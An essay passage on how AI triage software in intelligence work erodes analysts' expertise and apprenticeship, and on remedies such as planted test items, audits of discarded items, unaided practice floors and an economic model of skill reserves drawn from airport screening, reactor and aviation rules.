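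The model also assumes that the employer plans ahead. An analyst takes about seven years to become an expert, and most directors will have left by then. A director who cuts training saves money right away, but the shortage of experts appears under a successor. Elected governments may not object, because the reports will look fine in the meantime.

A senior analyst with a deadline often decides what a junior gets to do. Software can summarise the traffic in a minute, while a junior would take all day and need correcting. Juniors can therefore lose their apprenticeship without anyone deciding to abolish it, because their help becomes optional, as the trainees' help did in Beane's operating theatres. This seems a more likely danger for a secret service than competitors poaching its staff, and it would not show up in recruitment figures.

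### Drudgery and AI tutors

Much of the work juniors used to do may not be worth keeping. Someone who has geocoded a thousand addresses will learn very little from the next thousand. Ide's basic model assumes that every routine task moves a junior equally far toward an expert's knowledge, though a later part of the paper allows for chores that teach nothing. If software took over only those chores, juniors would have more time for work that teaches them, and a service would have no good reason to object.

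A chore can teach a great deal at first and nothing later. Counting vehicles for a month may give someone a good sense of what a normal base looks like, but counting them for three years adds little more. To find out how much is enough, a service could adapt the year-long test for lost skill and have a random half of its recruits sort images by hand for their first three months. If they later did no better on unsorted images than the other recruits, the sorting was not useful training.

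AI might also replace some of the teaching that juniors used to get from colleagues. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those given mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given none. People given help written by human tutors improved slightly less than the ChatGPT group, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

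Mathematics problems have known answers, which intelligence questions often lack. A trial by Kumar and colleagues, which Fan describes, is a better guide. In it, 968 participants practised responding to people with empathy while AI assessed their attempts and coached them, much as a senior analyst corrects a junior's draft. They improved by nearly one standard deviation, even though such tasks have no right answer to look up. In another trial, Alsaiari and colleagues found that students who got only questions to reflect on often failed to act on them, and that direct advice made students much more likely to revise their work. An AI tutor for beginners should therefore tell them when something is wrong and what it is.

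Today's models could surely ask a junior how a source came to know something, or why the fuel trucks are missing. They are available at any hour, and juniors may be less embarrassed to ask them a basic question. But some of what a senior analyst knows has never been written down, such as which colleague to call about an odd report. One of Johnston's analysts had taken 15 years to build a network of contacts. A model trained on an office's past reports might also pass on the official position even more faithfully than the senior staff do.

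An AI tutor also needs a learner's own work to correct. In the trial by Kumar and colleagues, people wrote their own responses before the AI assessed them. A junior analyst who only approves labels and edits machine drafts produces little for a tutor to assess, so a service that wants AI to teach its juniors would still have to let them do some sorting and drafting that its software could do faster.

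## What could keep supervisors able to do the job

Many current proposals for keeping supervisors capable resemble remedies that Bainbridge considered in 1983. She saw a difficulty in each, but some of these difficulties are smaller in triage than in a process plant.

### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge wrote that an operator who has to notice a rare event quickly needs an alarm, and if necessary "alarms on alarms". But too many flashing red lights confuse people. She also considered a screen showing what each reading should be. The operator will not watch that screen if the computer hardly ever fails, and a computer that can work out the right values can also compare them with the readings. In triage nobody knows the right values in advance, so the nearest thing to an alarm on the filter is a second model that checks what the filter discarded.

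Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Engineers counted people's gradual decline in performance as an advantage over machines, but a gradual decline in a machine is hard for a supervisor to notice. A filter that crashes probably does less harm than one that slowly gets worse at recognising a unit's messages. Because automatic control can hide a developing fault, she thought the system should also monitor its readings for unusual movements. Triage software could report a sudden change in how much it flags from each source, although a fault in the filter and a real silence from the enemy might look the same.

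If operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow. These may not be the most efficient methods. In triage, using them would mean missing more relevant messages. An analyst can follow a list of keywords and unit names, but a language model can find relevant messages that contain none of them.

Bainbridge suggested that operators could preserve their skill by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If that seemed "laughable", the plant would have to provide a simulator. The idea suits image triage better than plant control, because an analyst can sort a copy of the morning's images by hand while the software sorts the originals. This takes some of the analyst's time, but the service does not have to switch anything off.

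A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but training fast, accurate reactions takes a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted trainers to teach general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

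### Planting test items without faking failures

Supervisors miss rare items partly because they find so few of them. One possible remedy is to give them more to find, but Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

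Airports give screeners more to find without making any machine less reliable. Their X-ray systems add a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they spot something. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that screeners get a message when they find a test image, miss one, or raise an alarm on a bag without one. Screeners therefore learn about their own performance without anything suggesting that the X-ray machine is broken.

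This distinction would be easier to lose in triage. Unlike a basic X-ray machine, triage software judges every image, so a launcher planted among the discarded images looks like a mistake by the software. The analyst has to find out immediately that it was a test. Otherwise the service would be doing what Bainbridge rejected, and analysts might start sorting everything by hand again. The service also has to remove the planted items afterwards, or a fictional launcher could end up in a colleague's briefing.

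Planted items seem to help people find real ones, within limits. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback on those, students found more of the other Ts, and false alarms stayed rare.

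In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had planted most often, which may explain why. A fourth experiment showed that planted items could help even without feedback, so they probably work mainly by making a target seem more common.

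This is a serious limit for intelligence work, because a new type of launcher, like the letter that nobody planted, would not be among the test items. Test images of familiar launchers under familiar netting could draw analysts' attention to similar launchers and leave them no better at finding anything else. Becker and colleagues think that varied test items might help people search for a whole category, such as weapons, but they did not test this. They also planted many targets, raising the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25% in the first experiment. An auditor who reads 475 discarded items a day would need about 53 planted ones just to reach 10%.

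### What airports have learned from test images

Test items also measure how well people are doing. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million test images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years, to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that real differences between people accounted for 70% of the variation in scores. This is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences for the person, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

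An intelligence service could do this fairly easily. Planting one item per analyst per working day gives about 110 in half a year, and two a day would meet the higher standard.

When the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items, screeners who did well on test images were also more likely to catch them. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing such a test. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, less than their scores on test images would suggest. Earlier research found that about a third of the test images at one airport looked unrealistic, which can make them too easy.

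Scores rose during the four years, perhaps because screeners improved and perhaps because they had seen the same images before. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average approaches 90%. They also warn that a screener who reports something suspicious, and then learns that it was not a test image, may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. An analyst who queries an odd shape under a tree could make the same mistake.

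Such a programme can easily produce data that nobody uses, as happened in the United States. In 2016 GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that airports had submitted incomplete results every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, had not analysed the results nationally. When it did so in 2017, it concluded that test images were effective at keeping screeners vigilant but gave little information about how to train them, because the system chose the images at random. A service that wants to know whether its analysts can recognise launchers under netting therefore has to insert test images of them deliberately and track the results.

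### Audits, rotation and unaided judgement

Random audits of a filter's discarded items are too slow to catch individual misses, but they can help estimate how often the filter misses something, and planted items can improve that estimate. Suppose auditors read 5% of the discarded items for 200 days and find seven real misses, along with 70% of the items the service planted. The sample probably contained 7 ÷ 0.70 = 10 misses, so the whole pile would have contained 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200, or one a day. With only seven finds, the true rate could by chance be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2 a day. The estimate will also be too low if planted items are easier to spot than real ones, as they seem to be at airports.

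Auditing discarded items does not help the analyst working on today's reports, and it need not be that analyst's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which people look at results over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. The audit is systemic oversight, and a small team with the authority to have the filter retrained could do it better than analysts who fit it in between other tasks.

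The evidence for rotating staff is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a laboratory test in which 71 professional screeners did an hour of this work, half of them with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Both groups detected threats as well at the end of the hour as at the start, though the screeners without breaks reported more distress. In a four-month study at an airport, detection fell during longer sessions only when screeners inspected many images per minute. Buser suggests that sessions could last 30 to 40 minutes.

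These screeners knew how to do the work and looked at still images, much as image analysts do. The results fit the English mammography trial, in which reversing the reading order made almost no difference. Frequent rotation would probably spare analysts some discomfort but not help them find many more launchers. It could even do harm if it moved them between brigades, because they would lose track of both. Switching analysts between assisted and unaided versions of the same task makes more sense, because it gives them practice.

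A service can also have analysts judge a sample of items before they see the machine's result. An analyst who has already written "launcher" is less likely to abandon that judgment when the machine has drawn no box around the object. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and point out that it leaves a record for later analysis. Some employers already do something similar. Singh and colleagues mention workplaces that make people handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it. The oil company Shell requires staff early in their careers to frame a problem before they use AI.

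For triage, the sample has to include items the software discarded. If it came only from the flagged pile, the analyst would know the machine's answer in advance. Reviewing fifty images a day, half flagged and half discarded, would take 25 minutes at 30 seconds each. Analysts may not welcome this, since there is early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

Old cases can serve as simulators. The study in which ten analysts investigated the failed Ariane rocket was in effect a simulation that took each of them only three or four hours. A service could go further by giving analysts the original traffic from a past crisis, without summaries, and asking them to work out what was about to happen. This is close to what Bainbridge wanted, because only the trainer knows the outcome. According to a review that Gan and Gan cite, medical simulation with deliberate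 practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. It is less certain that simulation covers the full range of real cases. Experienced analysts will recognise a famous crisis, so the service would need obscure ones, which take time to prepare.

A second automated checker takes up less of analysts' time than any of these measures and does not get bored. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first and keeps working when the first fails. Two models that depend on the same outdated list of military units could go wrong at the same time.

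### Designing the job around the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues write about people who supervise AI agents, and give the broadest recent list of remedies. They argue that developers and employers should give the mental demands of supervision as much weight as the agent's capabilities. The table gives examples from each of their six groups of remedies, with a possible version for triage.

| Group | Proposals | Possible version for triage |
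|---|---|---|
| Making the supervisor think first | Pre-commitment; a prompt such as "what evidence would change your mind?" | The analyst says what the brigade is doing before opening the summary |
| Saving attention for decisions that need it | Limits on what the agent may do alone; review of related actions together; automatic checks of simple properties | Software checks dates and coordinates, and the analyst reviews a unit's messages as a batch |
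| Monitoring the supervisor | Time spent on reviews; how often the supervisor overrides the machine; planted errors | An alert when an analyst accepts 300 labels in a row |
| Training | Regular work without AI; lessons in judging fluent text and noticing one's own fatigue | Unaided searches of raw images |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Two analysts share the watch during a crisis |
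| Roles and rewards | Suitable expertise; no targets for volume; supervisors who do not benefit from approving the output | The office that bought the filter does not audit it |

They recommend combining several of these measures. One advantage of planted errors, audits, breaks and separate roles is that they do not depend on the supervisor's judgement at that moment, so they can still work when the supervisor is tired, whereas a prompt to think harder is much easier to ignore.

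The proposals come from earlier research on people and machines. Mitchell and colleagues did not test the combination, so nobody can yet say how much it would improve supervision or which parts matter most. They also warn that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Once people know what their employer measures, they may work towards the measure instead of the goal. For example, the programmers who found hidden defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues spent longer on their reviews, but an analyst who knows that managers track review time can leave an image open without examining it.

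### Practice floors in reactors and cockpits

Some industries have rules that require anyone who may have to take over from automation to have a minimum amount of recent practice. Ideally, only work done without automation would count toward that minimum, but the existing rules are less strict.

To keep an active licence, a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11% of a full-time quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. To fly passengers, an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

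These rules show that regulators can require a minimum amount of practice in demanding professions, but not that the chosen numbers are right. Shifts and landings also count toward the minimum when automation does much of the work. The airline pilots Casner and colleagues tested had presumably met the landing rule, yet nearly all of them made navigation errors without the flight computer. An intelligence service that counted days at a desk would also be counting work that software had largely done.

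Someone also has to record the practice. As Gan and Gan recount, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government inspector found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots were doing so.

### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

A floor would be unnecessary if sensible managers kept enough skill in reserve anyway. Gan and Gan examined this with an economic model of verification capacity, the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check. In the model, an organisation decides how much to spend on its reviewers' skill, which it needs most when an automated checker stops working.

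Reviewers in the model have three independent sources of evidence: what an untrained person would notice, their own skill, and the checker. The model expresses each as a squared sensitivity, d′², because the squares of independent sources can be added together. If reviewers raise false alarms on 5% of harmless items, the share of errors they detect is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + C) − 1.645)

where 0.25 is the untrained person's contribution, K is the reviewers' skill, C is the checker's contribution, and Φ turns a distance along a bell curve back into a share. When the checker fails, C drops to zero.

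The organisation then chooses the cheapest combination of practice, training and missed errors. The table shows the results for three checkers after a long period without a failure. The numbers come from a model with illustrative settings and are not measurements of any real organisation.

| Checker | C | Routine work kept for practice | Skill (K) | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
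|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The best checker raises error detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. But when it first fails, the people who used it detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for those who used the weakest checker.

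Skill adds very little to a checker that already catches nearly everything. According to the formula, raising reviewers' skill by one unit from 0.48 lifts detection from about 53% to 64% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with the best one. The extra skill costs the same in both cases. It would be valuable if the best checker failed, because it would then lift detection from 21.5% to about 37%. But a working checker has only a 3% chance of being down in the next period, so the organisation gives up routine practice and keeps a little cheap training.

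The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full consequences of every error. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the other organisation. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. The better checker is therefore a reasonable purchase, but it leaves the organisation badly exposed during failures.

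The result depends on several assumptions:

- Reviewers lose 15% of their skill in each period unless they practise or train.
- The checker is down for a fifth of the time in the long run, mostly in long spells, and contributes nothing while it is down.
- Everyone knows at once that it has failed, and rebuilding skill starts immediately.
- Errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and nobody times them to coincide with a failure.
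- Better software reduces the value of extra skill while it is working.

The third and fourth assumptions are too optimistic for machine triage. A filter can go wrong for months before anyone notices, and an adversary can choose when to act. Gan and Gan note that a strategic attacker would time a failure to start after a long period of good service, when people are least ready. The last assumption could be wrong in the other direction. If a better filter gave skilled analysts more time and better material, their skill might become more valuable while the filter worked.

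In the model by Singh and colleagues, by contrast, skill matters only when the AI fails, so a filter that catches more launchers while running would not by itself make practice less worthwhile. That assumption fits triage less well, because a skilled analyst can sometimes see a launcher that working software has missed.

Supervisors get even less practice if the organisation does not bear the full harm of its errors. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. Intelligence services may be in this position, since the people who suffer from a missed warning mostly work elsewhere.

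### How much skill to hold in reserve

A service might reply that it can retrain people after its software fails. A separate example by Gan and Gan shows why a plan to retrain does not replace a reserve. Suppose the service needs a skill level of 1 throughout a failure, loses 10% of its skill in each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure begins. If it starts at exactly 1, it drops to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps. To have 1 left at that point, it has to start with

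1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

or 37% more than it needs on the first day. At the 15% loss in the main illustration, the starting level would have to be 1 ÷ 0.85³ = 1.628.

These skill levels are easier to judge as detection rates. With the earlier formula and a 10% loss, people need to detect about 60% of all errors at the start to still detect half in the last period before help arrives. To still detect 90%, they need to start at about 96%. A period could be a month or a year. Nobody has measured the rate of loss for intelligence analysts, so a service would have to find out its own rate and how long its training takes.

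The reserve can be smaller if trained people are already due to arrive, or if working without the software restores skill quickly. The service could also postpone some decisions or accept more false alarms. In the model, if the best checker fails, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection from 21.5% to 50.6%. But on a day with 10,000 images, a 20% rate would produce nearly 2,000 false alarms, so a triage team could not use this option for long.

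### A practice floor for analysts

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could copy three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. For analysts who look for missile launchers, a first version might be:

1. Each quarter, the analyst spends four half-days, or 16 hours, searching images that the software has not marked.
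2. Once a year, the analyst takes an unaided test with 100 images that show launchers and 400 that do not.
3. An analyst who misses the practice or fails the test works for 40 hours beside a qualified colleague before supervising the software alone again.

The practice would take about 3% of the analyst's working time, much less than reactor operators need to keep their licences. At 30 seconds an image, an analyst could review 1,920 images in 16 hours, but at the usual base rate only about four would show a launcher. The service would have to add old images of launchers, including types that its software handles badly. It could copy the rest from the day's material, so that analysts also stay familiar with what an ordinary airfield looks like.

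The test would take about four hours. It needs so many empty images because false alarms are rare, so a small sample would give a poor estimate of their rate. With 100 images of each kind, the standard error of d′ in the model's intermediate case is about 0.25, and using 400 empty images reduces it to 0.16. Even then, a slight drop in one analyst's score could easily be chance, so managers should look for declines across a team or over several years before they blame anyone. The scores would also somewhat overstate the analysts' ability, because one test image in five shows a launcher and people miss fewer targets when targets are common.

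An all-source analyst needs a different exercise, because the skills most at risk are noticing what is missing and piecing together an account from unsorted reports. Once a quarter, the analyst could spend two days working through all the traffic from an old case except one regular source, which a trainer has removed. Pairing a junior analyst with an experienced one for the exercise would restore a little of the old apprenticeship.

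In the model by Gan and Gan, a floor like this, which requires organisations to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails, adds about 15% to costs with the best checker. It adds nothing with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them already keep enough skill. A service with excellent software would therefore need the rule most and have the strongest reason to object to it.

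The 16 hours are only a starting guess. The test matters more than the hours, because people can click through images without taking them in. The service might require its analysts to find seven launchers in ten without software. If both those who practise for eight hours a quarter and those who practise for 16 meet that standard, it can halve the practice. If neither group does, the analysts need more practice or a different kind.
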